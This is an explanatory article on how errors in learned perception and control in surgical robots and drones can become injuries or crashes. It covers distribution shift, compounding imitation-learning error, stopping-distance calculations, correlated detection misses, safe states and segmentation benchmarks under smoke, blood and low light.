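# How fragile deep learning could cause harm in surgical robots and drones, and how engineers have measured the risk

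## The learned parts of surgical robots and drones, and the ways they fail

Surgical robots and drones are cyber-physical systems, machines in which software senses the physical world and moves things in it. A surgical robot holds instruments inside a patient's body, usually through small incisions and under the control of a surgeon at a nearby console. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. For most of their history, both ran on software that engineers wrote rule by rule. More recently, engineers have used deep learning for parts of the work. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers and millions of internal numbers, called weights, that are set by training on examples.

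Neural networks do two jobs in surgical robots and drones. Learned perception uses sensor data to estimate what is present and where, such as which patch of an image is liver or which dark line is a cable. A learned policy turns observations into movement commands. Either can be fragile, meaning that its performance drops sharply after a modest change in inputs or operating conditions, sometimes one that a person would hardly notice. Whether the drop hurts anyone depends on the rest of the machine.

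### The control loop

Surgical robots and drones both repeat one cycle many times a second. Sensors take a reading, perception software interprets it, a planner or policy chooses a movement, a low-level controller turns it into motor commands, and the machine moves. The movement changes what the sensors pick up next, so engineers call this closed-loop operation.

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, describe a complete surgical loop built to remove the appendix of a live rabbit with two general-purpose robot arms. The sensors are an endoscope (a camera on a thin tube) and gauges for the roll, tilt and depth of each instrument. One network condenses the camera image into a list of features. Another estimates which phase the operation has reached: approach, lift, approach for the cut, or cut. A third, called a diffusion policy, starts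 from random numbers and refines them over eight rounds into a movement. It outputs the next 16 small steps for both arms, along with the jaw openings and a request for cutting current. The robot carries out three of those steps, then the policy plans again.

From there on, the software is conventional. It converts the steps into the arms' coordinates and caps the arms' speed. One routine stops an arm that nears the limits of its joints. Another aborts if an instrument's shaft moves more than 5 mm from the point where it enters the abdomen. Current flows only if the network's signal for it exceeds a threshold twice in a row, the cutting jaw is closed, the system is armed, and the operator's interlock allows it.

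Other designs separate perception from movement more sharply. In *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2025), neural networks outline the tissue and locate key points on it. The robot uses these outlines and points to stretch the gallbladder with one arm and dissect with the other. On an ordinary teleoperated robot, the surgeon both perceives the tissue and decides how to move the instruments.

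*Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) divides a robot into perception, planning and control, and this division fits a bridge-inspection drone well. The drone carries a camera, a satellite-positioning receiver and motion sensors. A conventional filter combines the position and motion readings to estimate the drone's location and tilt, while a neural network identifies obstacles in the camera image. A planner, often a classical search for the best-scoring path across a map, then produces a series of waypoints. The low-level controller, which sets the speed of the propellers, is typically a PID controller. It adds up three corrections: one for the present gap between the desired and actual state, one for the accumulated gap, and one for how fast the gap is changing. A PID controller has no learned parts and is very reliable, but if a waypoint is wrong,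 it will still steer the drone there accurately.

Some research drones use a learned policy instead of a planner. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a race in which a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second.

### Levels of autonomy

Surgeons and engineers grade robots by how much the machine does without a person. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) uses a scale from 0 to 5. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) uses a very similar scale that starts at 1. The drone column below is a loose analogy, not an official scale.

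| Level | In surgery | Roughly comparable in a drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Surgeon works with hand-held instruments | Pilot sets the thrust directly, without stabilisation |
| 1, robot assistance | Surgeon steers every movement from a console (teleoperation) | Pilot steers with sticks while the autopilot keeps the aircraft level |
| 2, task autonomy | Robot runs a preprogrammed action for one task | Drone lands or flies home on command |
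| 3, conditional or supervised autonomy | Robot proposes a plan for this patient; surgeon approves it and watches | Drone plans a route around obstacles while the pilot watches |
| 4, high autonomy | Robot carries out a procedure with little intervention | Drone flies a whole mission; one person oversees several aircraft |
| 5, full autonomy | No surgeon takes part | No pilot takes part |

Researchers do not always agree on a surgical robot's level of autonomy. Lee and colleagues put a robot that mills bone for knee and hip implants at level 3, whereas Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, rate autonomous bone milling as level 4. A single level also leaves out the robot's surroundings. A working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology addressed this with a framework for unmanned vehicles, including aircraft, that scores independence from humans, difficulty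 of the environment and difficulty of the mission separately, each from 1 to 10. Nagy and Haidegger adapted it to surgery. They also note that reaction time becomes important from autonomy level 3 upwards, because the machine must recognise an unexpected event and either resolve it or hand control to the surgeon.

### What is in use and what is still in the laboratory

Robotic surgery on patients is still mostly level 1 (Gumbs et al., August 2026). Intuitive (2026), which makes the level 1 da Vinci robot, counts more than 20 million procedures to date. Clinics also use machines that cut tissue on their own under supervision, as in laser eye surgery and bone milling, but these machines follow sequences that engineers programmed, not ones that a network learned.

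Few surgical robots use learned components. Lee and colleagues found 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They placed 42 at autonomy level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. Only two had machine learning in their FDA submissions, for tasks such as steering the endoscope camera, registering the patient's position and measuring distances. The present figure is probably higher, because the count stops in December 2023 and manufacturers advertised machine learning in three more robots whose FDA summaries did not mention it. Still, in July 2026 Intuitive listed supervised autonomy as the last of five layers of its AI plans and called it a "longer-term vision", even though it has commercial reasons to sound further along.

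Some learned policies can operate by themselves in the laboratory. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that their robot completed the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal on all eight pig gallbladders tested outside the body, without human intervention. Yee and colleagues' policy completed three of four appendectomies in live rabbits while a surgeon supervised and told it which phase came next. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) describes autonomous surgery as largely confined to academic research, and the *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that people will continue to lead complex soft-tissue operations for the foreseeable future.

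Drone makers have adopted learned perception more readily than makers of surgical robots. Consumer camera drones can follow a moving person and brake for obstacles, and some makers use neural networks for this. Fully learned flight, as in the race against the Swiss champion, is mainly a research subject.

### Five kinds of failure

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a network's training data and the conditions in use. A single input unlike anything in the training data is called an out-of-distribution input. According to the National Academies, human champions easily beat the racing drone's learned policy once the organisers changed the track a little, because its training did not carry over. Yee and colleagues' phase predictor had the same problem in the live animals, where it agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of control steps. An earlier test on a rabbit cadaver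 had shown that the predictor could not recover from a premature jump, because its phase could only move forward. It typically reached the final phase within about 10 seconds.

Corruption is natural degradation of the image. In surgery, cutting with electric current makes smoke, which can blur the edge between gallbladder and liver that a segmentation network has to trace. For a drone, the equivalent might be motion blur or fading light. Corruption does not always make a network fail. On the *SRT-H* project page, Kim and colleagues show their policy still working well after they added red dye to imitate blood, even though its training included no images that looked like this.

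An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a network err. The best-known physical examples involve cars. Neupane and colleagues cite researchers who, in 2020, made Tesla cars speed up by 50 miles per hour by subtly altering a speed-limit sign. An attacker could similarly alter the printed marker that a drone uses to land.

Compounding error occurs when a learned policy runs in closed loop. A small wrong movement leads to a slightly unfamiliar view, on which the policy is more likely to err again. In the longest rabbit operation, the policy was in control for 34.2 seconds at five steps a second, or 171 steps. If a policy made a mistake once in a thousand steps, and no mistake affected later steps, the expected number of wrong steps would be 0.17. If the first mistake carried the robot so far from its training demonstrations that every later step was wrong too,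 the expected number would be about 14. Real policies fall somewhere between these two cases. While mistakes are rare, the expected number of wrong steps grows in proportion to the length of the task in the first case and roughly with its square in the second.

To address this problem in *SRT-H*, demonstrators deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how to recover. Yee and colleagues fixed a related problem by leaving the jaw's current opening out of the policy's inputs. With that input, the policy had learned to keep a jaw closed merely because it was already closed.

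Computing faults can occur even when the scene is easy to interpret. A stray particle or a dip in voltage can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The rabbit system ran its vision network in 16-bit numbers. In that format, flipping the lowest bit of a stored 0.5 changes it to about 0.5005, which will rarely matter, but flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to 32,768. Delay is also a fault, because a command that was correct for where the tissue was a second ago may be wrong now.

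### Why confidence is a poor warning

Networks that sort images into classes usually attach a confidence to each answer, and a low value looks like a natural alarm. The trouble lies in how the number comes about. The network computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into shares of one:

p(class i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

A network with three classes, liver, gallbladder and instrument, might give them raw scores of 6, 1 and 0, which the formula converts to 99% confidence in liver. If the image shows smoke, the three confidences still add up to 100%, because there is no class for "none of these". Training raises the correct class's score on training images, but it doesn't force the scores to be similar on other kinds of images, so distribution shift and corruption can both produce confident mistakes.

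Confidence scores are even less reliable against adversarial inputs, because an attacker can search for the alteration that makes the wrong class score highest. A flipped bit can have the same effect by accident, since a raw score of 32,768 among ordinary ones becomes 100% confidence. Confidence scores don't catch compounding error either, because each movement may look normal by itself and a typical diffusion policy outputs movements without a confidence score. On familiar data, low confidence does tend to go with more mistakes, so the score has some use, but it is least reliable in the conditions where a warning would be most valuable.

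### From error to risk

An error is a wrong output from a network. A task failure occurs when the machine does not complete its assigned job. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, harm is injury to a person, and risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. People often treat one of these as if it were the next, and the rabbit operations show why that is a mistake.

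In the animal operations by Yee and colleagues, the phase predictor disagreed with the surgeon on about three steps in four. The surgeon's keypress replaced the predicted phase, so the wrong phases never reached the arms. Three operations were completed this way. The fourth failed, but not because of a network error. One arm began in an awkward joint position, the conventional joint-limit routine stopped it before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation without visible abnormality.

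A hazard can also end without causing harm. In one *SRT-H* recording, the clip applier reaches for two tubes when it should clip one, and the high-level policy then corrects it. In a living patient, this error would have been a hazard until it was corrected.

Suppose a drone's obstacle-detection network misses a power cable, but the planned route happens to pass two metres above it. The network has made an error, but the drone completes its task. That stretch of flight is still a hazard, because for a second or two a gust could have pushed the drone into the cable, although nobody is hurt. The risk depends on how often such misses occur, how often the wind or the route turns one into a collision, and who is underneath. The same network with the same error rate carries far less risk over a ploughed field than over a school playground.

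## How a wrong output becomes an injury or a crash

Whether a wrong output hurts anyone depends on how large the error is, how long it lasts, how much physical margin the machine has, how much time remains to correct the error, and whether the machine has a safe state, meaning a condition it can enter and stay in without harming anyone. If a network misplaces the edge of the liver by 1 mm for a tenth of a second, nothing happens as long as the nearest blade is 2 cm away, but a blade already cutting along that edge may cut 1 mm into the liver.

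### Stopping distance and clearance

A drone that has to stop for an obstacle covers some distance before it starts to slow down, and more while it slows. Call its speed v, the delay before braking t, and the deceleration a. The stopping distance is then

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

A drone flying at 10 m/s, with a 0.2 s delay before it brakes at 5 m/s², travels 2 m during the delay and 10 m while braking, so it stops in 12 m. These values are illustrative, as are those in the other worked examples below. If the drone's camera takes 10 frames a second and the detection network misses an obstacle in five consecutive frames, braking starts half a second later and the stopping distance grows by 5 m to 17 m. For an obstacle that first comes into range at 15 m, the drone would stop 3 m short without the misses but hit it at about 4.5 m/s with them.

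Engineers can also turn the equation round and ask how fast a drone may fly. Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*, do this for an air taxi descending to land. If D is the distance at which the aircraft is sure to detect an obstacle, the highest safe speed is

v = √[(a·t)² + 2a·D] − a·t

With D at 12 m and the same braking, the safe speed is 10 m/s when the delay is 0.2 s. Allowing for five missed frames raises the delay to 0.7 s and lowers the safe speed to 8 m/s.

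The simple equation underestimates the braking distance. *Aero-VPA* (2026), which describes a learned flight policy with a braking fallback, has the drone slow down smoothly, so it reaches full deceleration only halfway through braking. The braking distance is then 3v²/(4a), which is 50% longer, and the illustrative drone needs 15 m instead of 10 m. A multirotor also has to tilt before it can brake. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) therefore assumes no braking during the control delay and the rotation. If the drone must rotate 40 degrees at 200 degrees a second, the rotation adds 0.2 s and 2 m.

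Some drones dodge instead of stopping. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, use a formula from an earlier analysis, *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, for a drone that must slip sideways past a fixed obstacle:

v_max = R / [t + 2√(s/a)]

Here R is the detection range, s is the sideways distance needed, and a is the sideways acceleration. With a range of 2 m, a sideways move of 0.8 m and an acceleration of 10 m/s², a camera with a latency of 26 ms allows a top speed of 3.38 m/s. An event camera, which reports changes in brightness almost as they happen, has a latency of 7 ms and allows 3.49 m/s. The faster sensor adds only 0.11 m/s, while doubling the range would double the top speed. Missed frames have a larger effect because they last much longer than ordinary sensor latency. Half a second of them lowers the limit to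 about 1.9 m/s.

In surgery, the distances are measured in millimetres. An instrument 2 mm from a blood vessel and moving toward it at 10 mm/s touches it in 0.2 s. A person or an automatic system has to notice the error and stop the arm within that time, which is about as long as a person needs to react to a simple visual signal. A runtime monitor that takes longer to raise its alarm cannot prevent the contact. If the network has also misplaced the vessel by 1 mm, only 0.1 s may be left. Slowing the instrument to 2 mm/s extends the time to cover the full 2 mm to one second.

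Aircraft that meet in open sky have far more time to react. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025), which describes a camera-based system for detecting and avoiding other aircraft, gives a calculated reaction time of 13 to 14 seconds for head-on encounters. An error lasting half a second would use up about 4% of that time, but it is more than twice the time available for the surgical instrument.

### Why accuracy per frame misleads

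Developers often report how accurate a vision network is on single frames. If a drone makes 100 approaches to an obstacle, with 100 frames in each, a network that misses the obstacle in 1% of frames will miss it 100 times. If each approach contains one miss, the drone loses at most 1 m of stopping distance each time and, with a little margin, always stops. If all 100 misses fall in one approach, the drone never detects the obstacle on that approach and flies into it, even though the network is still 99% accurate overall.

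Some safety calculations treat misses as independent. *EdgeFlowNet* (2024), which presents a compact vision network for small robots, estimates the chance of missing an obstacle N times in a row by raising the single-frame miss rate to the power N. For a 1% miss rate and five frames, this gives one in ten billion. The calculation is valid only if a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely.

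In practice, an error in one frame usually persists in the next, because consecutive frames look alike and contain the same smoke or low sun. This is a particular problem with an aircraft on a collision course. *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course* (2021) explains that the aircraft's bearing stays constant, so it hardly moves in the image. Because it is a small, dim patch in nearly the same place, whatever made the network miss it in one frame will probably make the network miss it in the next.

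In a simple model, a detector misses 1% of frames overall, but after one miss the chance of another is 90%, so the average gap in detection lasts ten frames. The chance that it misses all five frames in any given run of five is then 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.7%, roughly 66 million times higher than if misses were independent.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used this kind of model to make a simulated self-driving car fail to detect the vehicle ahead in some frames. They separately varied the share of frames with a detection and the length of the gaps between detections, and ran each setting at least 30 times. More frequent detection prevented more collisions until it reached about 75% of frames, where the success rate levelled off. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect. Even with a low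 detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. The 75% figure can't be assumed to apply to drones, because it comes from one driving program in one traffic situation.

Tracking software can bridge short gaps in detection by remembering where an object was. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car whose tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and calculates that five more misses lead to a crash with a stopped car ahead. The car's safety engineers need to know how often 14 misses occur in a row, which a single-frame miss rate does not show. *The missing link* (2021), on building safety arguments for automated driving, says developers should state how they derive the probability of a dangerous sequence from the probability of single-frame errors. It also allows this relationship to vary with conditions, since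 misses may cluster more in fog than in sunshine.

Requiring several frames before acting means that an aircraft is closer by the time it is detected. *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019) tested a detector that reports an aircraft only after it has been present in a set number of sequential frames. Eliminating every false alarm in the test flights required 31 frames, which gave a mean detection range of 1,560 m. Shorter windows detected aircraft further away but raised more false alarms.

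### Why small errors compound

Missed frames prolong an error from outside the policy, but errors can also compound through the policy's own movements. This compounding is a known weakness of imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats every recorded moment as a separate example of what to do in a given situation.

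Suppose a task has T steps, and let ε be the policy's average chance of choosing a different action from the expert in the situations the expert encounters. Until its first mistake, the policy acts exactly as the expert would, so it faces the same situations and ε still applies. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is therefore at most T × ε.

After that mistake, the policy may be in a situation that no demonstration covered, and ε guarantees nothing there. In the worst case, it gets every remaining step wrong. If a wrong step costs at most 1, the first mistake can cost at most T. Multiplying the chance of the mistake by its greatest cost gives

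extra cost compared with the expert ≤ (T × ε) × T = T²ε

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved this bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. For the 171-step rabbit operation, with one mistake per thousand steps, the bound is about 29. This is roughly twice the earlier estimate of 14 because the bound treats a first mistake at any step as if it affected the entire task. Doubling the task to 342 steps raises the bound to about 117.

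In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) assume that each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1 and that any departure from the expert's action is an error. The error rate ε is measured in situations the expert encounters, not those the policy encounters. They assume nothing about whether the policy can recover from an error. They point to constructed problems in which the total penalty grows with the square of the number of steps T, so tightening the bound requires further assumptions.

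If mistakes are recoverable, so that the expert could take over after any wrong action with at most u in extra cost, the bound becomes u × T × ε, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But ε must then be measured in the situations that the policy itself gets into. Ross and Bagnell's second paper, with Gordon, introduces a method called DAgger for training the policy on those situations. The policy runs, the expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the policy is retrained with those answers added to the data. They tested DAgger on video games, where a crash does no damage. A surgical policy would need to do its practice runs on a phantom or ex vivo tissue.

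Later theorists have argued about how general the square law is. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that without further assumptions no algorithm can do better, even if the learner may question the expert during training. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove a bound that grows only in proportion to T. They assume that the expert is deterministic, the network can represent the expert exactly, the same weights serve every time step, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises giving the expert's action a low probability. If the total penalty for a task also has a fixed ceiling however long the task is, the bound does not depend on T. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with this. The square law returns if the policy has separate weights for every step, but engineers do not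 normally build robot policies that way.

Robots pose a further difficulty because their actions are continuous. A policy choosing among chess moves can match the expert exactly, but if a surgical policy outputs a movement of 1.003 mm where the surgeon made one of 1.000 mm, that counts as a mistake, and it will happen at nearly every step. This puts ε close to 1, which makes the T²ε bound useless. The outcome depends instead on whether small deviations grow or shrink.

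Suppose each step multiplies the existing deviation by a fixed factor and adds 0.01 mm of new error. With a factor of 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 0.1 mm. With a factor of 1.1, it passes 2 mm at the 32nd step and reaches 11.6 mm by the 50th, which takes ten seconds at five steps a second.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this exponential growth can happen even in a stable system, one where disturbances die away by themselves. Their argument uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. The corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other, so a policy imitating the expert risks choosing the wrong ones. The result applies to smooth, deterministic policies. In an experiment on a system designed to be difficult, plain behaviour cloning drifted badly, and a diffusion policy did better.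 Action chunking, which means carrying out several actions before observing again, helped further. Sending no commands eventually beat every learned policy, because the system settled down when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that behaviour cloning can avoid the problem if the demonstrations are varied enough.

Researchers disagree about why action chunking helps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) attributes the benefit to stability. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) argues that the main reason is that the policy acts on slightly older observations, which have had less time to accumulate error. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested the stability explanation by injecting small errors into twelve manipulation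 tasks. The error clearly shrank in few states. It grew in many of the states where he could measure a rate, and replanning seldom reversed the growth. These results are evidence against stability as the whole explanation, and they also suggest that the physics of a task often will not correct a robot's small mistakes.

Chunking also slows reactions. Yee and colleagues' rabbit policy left 0.6 s between plans. An instrument moving at 10 mm/s would travel 6 mm in that time, three times the clearance in the earlier example. A designer who lengthens the chunks to reduce drift therefore has to make the robot move more slowly or let separate software interrupt a chunk.

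### Safe states

A surgical robot arm that isn't touching tissue can usually stop without harming the patient while the surgeon checks the screen. But if the arm is holding a bleeding vessel closed, stopping helps only temporarily, because someone still has to seal the vessel. Meanwhile, the tissue moves with each breath while the instrument stays still, and releasing the vessel restarts the bleeding.

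When a surgical robot fails, the surgeon has to take over and may not be ready. Nagy and Haidegger warn that surgeons may lose track of the situation while a robot works by itself, and that their manual skills may fade, which matters most if the robot seldom fails. They also put stopping acute bleeding in their highest category of task difficulty, because it requires anatomical knowledge and the ability to anticipate what will happen next. The surgeon is therefore most likely to have to take over when doing so is hardest. Few studies of surgical automation test this hand-over.

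The closest a multirotor can come to freezing is to stop and hover, since it stays up only while its motors turn. Bansal and colleagues use this as the fallback for their air taxi. A conventional algorithm checks laser range readings for obstacles that the neural network has missed, and overrides the descent if it finds one in the landing path. The override works only if the aircraft can stop within the range at which the laser is certain to detect the obstacle. By their formula, a laser with readings 1 degree apart is certain to detect an obstacle half a metre across only within about 14 m. The illustrative drone, flying at 10 m/s, could just stop in that distance.

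Hovering also drains the battery and requires a reasonable estimate of position. The drone eventually has to land, and finding a clear spot may depend on the same vision network that has just failed. A drone that lands blindly may hit someone, so approval methods account for the number of people below.

Researchers have rarely built such protections into learned surgical robots. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies and found that fewer than 3% of the applied ones included explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation against regulatory standards.

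### Compound failures

Errors that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the earlier drone, flying at 10 m/s, can detect an obstacle from 20 m. Five missed frames increase its stopping distance to 17 m, so it still stops in time. If a heavy load also reduces its braking to 4 m/s², it needs 19.5 m and still avoids the obstacle. But a planner that receives no obstacle from the network may treat the path as clear and speed up. If the drone accelerates at 2 m/s² during the missed frames, it reaches 11 m/s before the network detects the obstacle. With normal braking, it would stop just short of 20 m. With the heavy load, it needs 22.6 m and hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. Testing the camera, the planner or the brakes alone would not have shown this.

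Piazzoni and colleagues found a similar interaction in their simulated car. They gave it perfect detection of a pedestrian crossing the road but made the tracker lose its history at random, so the software often treated the pedestrian as a new object. Without past positions, it could not estimate the pedestrian's speed. As the chance of losing the track approached one half, the car failed to predict that its path would cross the pedestrian's and did not brake. The researchers modelled this scenario on the failures behind a fatal crash in March 2018, in which an experimental self-driving car hit a pedestrian at night.

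Nagy and Haidegger point out that the position of a surgical robot's instrument tip depends on the accuracy of the arm, the alignment between camera and arm, the tracking of the instrument and the estimate of the target's position. If each of these four introduces an independent error of 0.5 mm, the combined error is typically about 1 mm. If the errors are all in the same direction, they add up to 2 mm, which is the entire clearance in the earlier example.

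Hardware limits can also make a safeguard fail. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) tests a safety filter, a program that changes a drone's commands just enough to keep it clear of obstacles. With acceleration capped at 0.5 m/s², the filter had no acceptable command at 352 moments, and the drone overlapped an obstacle by 1.4 m. Raising the cap to 0.75 m/s² solved the problem. The failed run followed its planned route more closely than any other, with a typical error of 0.40 m compared with 0.83 m at the higher cap, because the drone had not swerved enough to avoid obstacles.

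## Errors of learned vision and movement in surgical robots

A robot that acts on endoscope images has to find its own instruments, tell one tissue from another and judge distances. Engineers often train a separate network for each job. A learned policy may instead do all three jobs internally and output only movements, so nobody can check a labelled image before the arm moves.

### How a vision error reaches the patient

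Instrument segmentation marks the pixels that belong to an instrument. The robot's joint sensors also give the instruments' positions, but *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that some of these sensors are imprecise. Suppose blood covers the last 5 mm of a pair of scissors and the segmentation network misses that part. Software that keeps the scissors away from a blood vessel then measures the gap from 5 mm behind the tip, so the tip can puncture the vessel while the calculated gap still looks safe.

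Anatomy recognition networks label tissue. In gallbladder removal, the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, and the cystic artery, which supplies it with blood. The common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine, lies close by and must not be cut. Surgeons sometimes mistake it for the cystic duct and cut it, and the patient may then need major repair surgery. A robot whose network swapped the labels of the two ducts would also cut the common bile duct, even if its movements were perfectly accurate. Programming the robot to stay clear of obstacles would not help, because it is supposed to touch and cut its target.

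Networks that label anatomy can also assist a surgeon who does the cutting. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* (2026) describes automatic segmentation as support that complements surgical expertise. The surgeon can overrule a wrong label but may also believe it. Injury reports about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, allege that wrong guidance has contributed to harm.

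Depth estimation gives the distance from the camera to each point in the scene. If it overestimates the distance to the tissue, the arm keeps moving after contact. If the tissue pushes back with 0.5 newtons for every millimetre of compression, a depth error of 4 mm produces a force of 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a 200 g object, unless a force limit stops the arm first. At that force, a blunt instrument might only bruise the tissue, but a needle could pierce it.

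### Smoke, blood and low light

Ordinary surgical video is a poor test of how smoke affects a network. Smoke appears mostly where a hot instrument is touching tissue, so the network's score in smoky frames also depends on where the instruments are. *SegSTRONG-C* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by having a robot repeat the same motion under different conditions. An operator moved two da Vinci arms in front of animal tissue while a computer recorded the motion. The robot, running on the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research version of the commercial system, then replayed the motion with a fog machine running, with fake blood, with the camera light turned down, and over different tissue. Another replay, against a black background, made the instruments easy to outline, and those outlines served as the correct answers for scoring.

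The researchers turned the recordings into a public competition. Entrants trained their networks on 11 clean sequences, and the organisers tested the networks on three other sequences with smoke, blood or low light. The main score was the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of instrument pixels that the network marked correctly, FP the number of other pixels that it marked as instrument, and FN the number of instrument pixels that it missed. A perfect outline scores 1. The organisers also tested some well-known networks themselves:

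| Network and training video | Clean | Different tissue | Blood | Smoke | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet++, clean only | 0.970 | 0.946 | 0.931 | 0.866 | 0.782 |
| nnU-Net, clean only | 0.970 | 0.945 | 0.752 | 0.884 | 0.678 |
| Mask2Former, clean only | 0.958 | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.867 | 0.741 |
| UNet++, all conditions | 0.969 | not given | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.941 |

UNet++ and nnU-Net score equally well on clean video, so an engineer comparing only those scores would not learn that one copes with blood far better than the other. The fake blood covered parts of the instruments, and the networks tended to miss those parts. If missed pixels were the only errors, nnU-Net's score of 0.752 would mean that it found about 60% of the instrument. Smoke tended to cause the opposite error, because networks sometimes mistook translucent white patches for metal.

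Retraining UNet++ on every condition removed almost all of the performance loss under blood and smoke. Most of that loss therefore came from distribution shift, and the images still held enough information to find the instruments. Some of the loss in low light remained, and Ding and colleagues conclude that darkness had also removed details that no amount of training could restore. Adding smoky frames equal to about 20% of the clean training set was enough to close the gap for smoke, while blood required about 80%.

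Entrants had no such footage, so most altered clean images to look smoky, bloody or dark. The best entry in each condition scored 0.942 under blood, 0.966 under smoke and 0.910 in low light. The paper's summary gives the average of these scores, 0.939, as the winners' result, but they come from two teams that each averaged about 0.93. Both teams had designed their training around the announced conditions. Ding and colleagues warn against assuming that the same networks would cope with an unannounced condition, which in an operating room might be a fogged lens or a splash of rinsing fluid.

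Ding and colleagues also tried larger versions of UNet++ and Mask2Former, but the added size helped little. They then tested SAM3, a newer general-purpose network that can find objects from a description in words. It scored 0.613 on clean video and 0.002 in low light, where it found almost nothing. When the researchers marked a few points on the instruments for it, the scores rose to 0.900 and 0.576. Its predecessor, SAM2, scored 0.891 on clean video, but a version with extra training on surgical video scored only 0.812. The researchers suspect that the extra training video looked too different from their own.

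In all of these tests, the arms moved without touching anything. The scores measure pixel errors in a setting where the instruments could not cut or pull tissue or cause bleeding.

### A different hospital

Networks can also lose accuracy on clear video from a hospital outside their training data. In *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos*, Kiyasseh, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained a system called SAIS to recognise surgeons' gestures in recordings of robotic operations, using only video from the University of Southern California. They then applied SAIS to recordings from St. Antonius Hospital in Gronau, Germany.

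The performance measure was the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random clip showing the gesture than to a random clip without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For a cold cut, which is a cut with scissors and no electrical heat, the AUC fell from 0.823 in California to 0.702 in Gronau. SAIS therefore ranked about 18% of such pairs wrongly in California and about 30% in Gronau.

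Kiyasseh and colleagues suggest that the surgeons worked differently or that the amount of blood in view differed. They also suggest that recognition of cold cuts worsened more than recognition of clip placement because clips look much the same everywhere. Their figures don't really support this, because the AUC for clips fell more, from 0.974 to 0.831, although clips were still easier to recognise than cold cuts. The AUC for camera movements hardly changed, from 0.909 to 0.899. A change of operation could reduce performance as much as a change of hospital. For a hooking gesture, the AUC fell from 0.768 in prostate removal to 0.615 in partial kidney removal, not much better than guessing.

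SAIS only labels recordings, so its errors cannot injure anyone directly. They could cause harm if a robot used the labels to decide what to do next, as the rabbit system did with the labels from its phase predictor. On full-length recordings of surgeons freeing the nerves beside the prostate, SAIS mislabeled some cuts made with heat as cold cuts. A robot that confused the two during this step could burn a nerve.

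### Misjudged depth

A stereo endoscope has two lenses a few millimetres apart. Software finds the same point in both images and works out its depth from the sideways shift between them. If f is the focal length in pixels, b the distance between the lenses and s the shift in pixels, the depth is z = f·b/s. An error of δ pixels in the shift then produces

depth error ≈ z²·δ/(f·b)

If a stereo endoscope has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 4 mm apart, a one-pixel error in matching the two images makes tissue 80 mm away appear 1.6 mm too near or too far. Lenses 60 mm apart, about as far as human eyes, would reduce the error to 0.1 mm, but an endoscope that wide would not fit through a small incision. Sheng and colleagues add that organ surfaces often have little texture or repeat the same pattern, so software easily matches the wrong points. The organ is also often less than 10 cm from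 the camera, which is too close for most 3D sensors.

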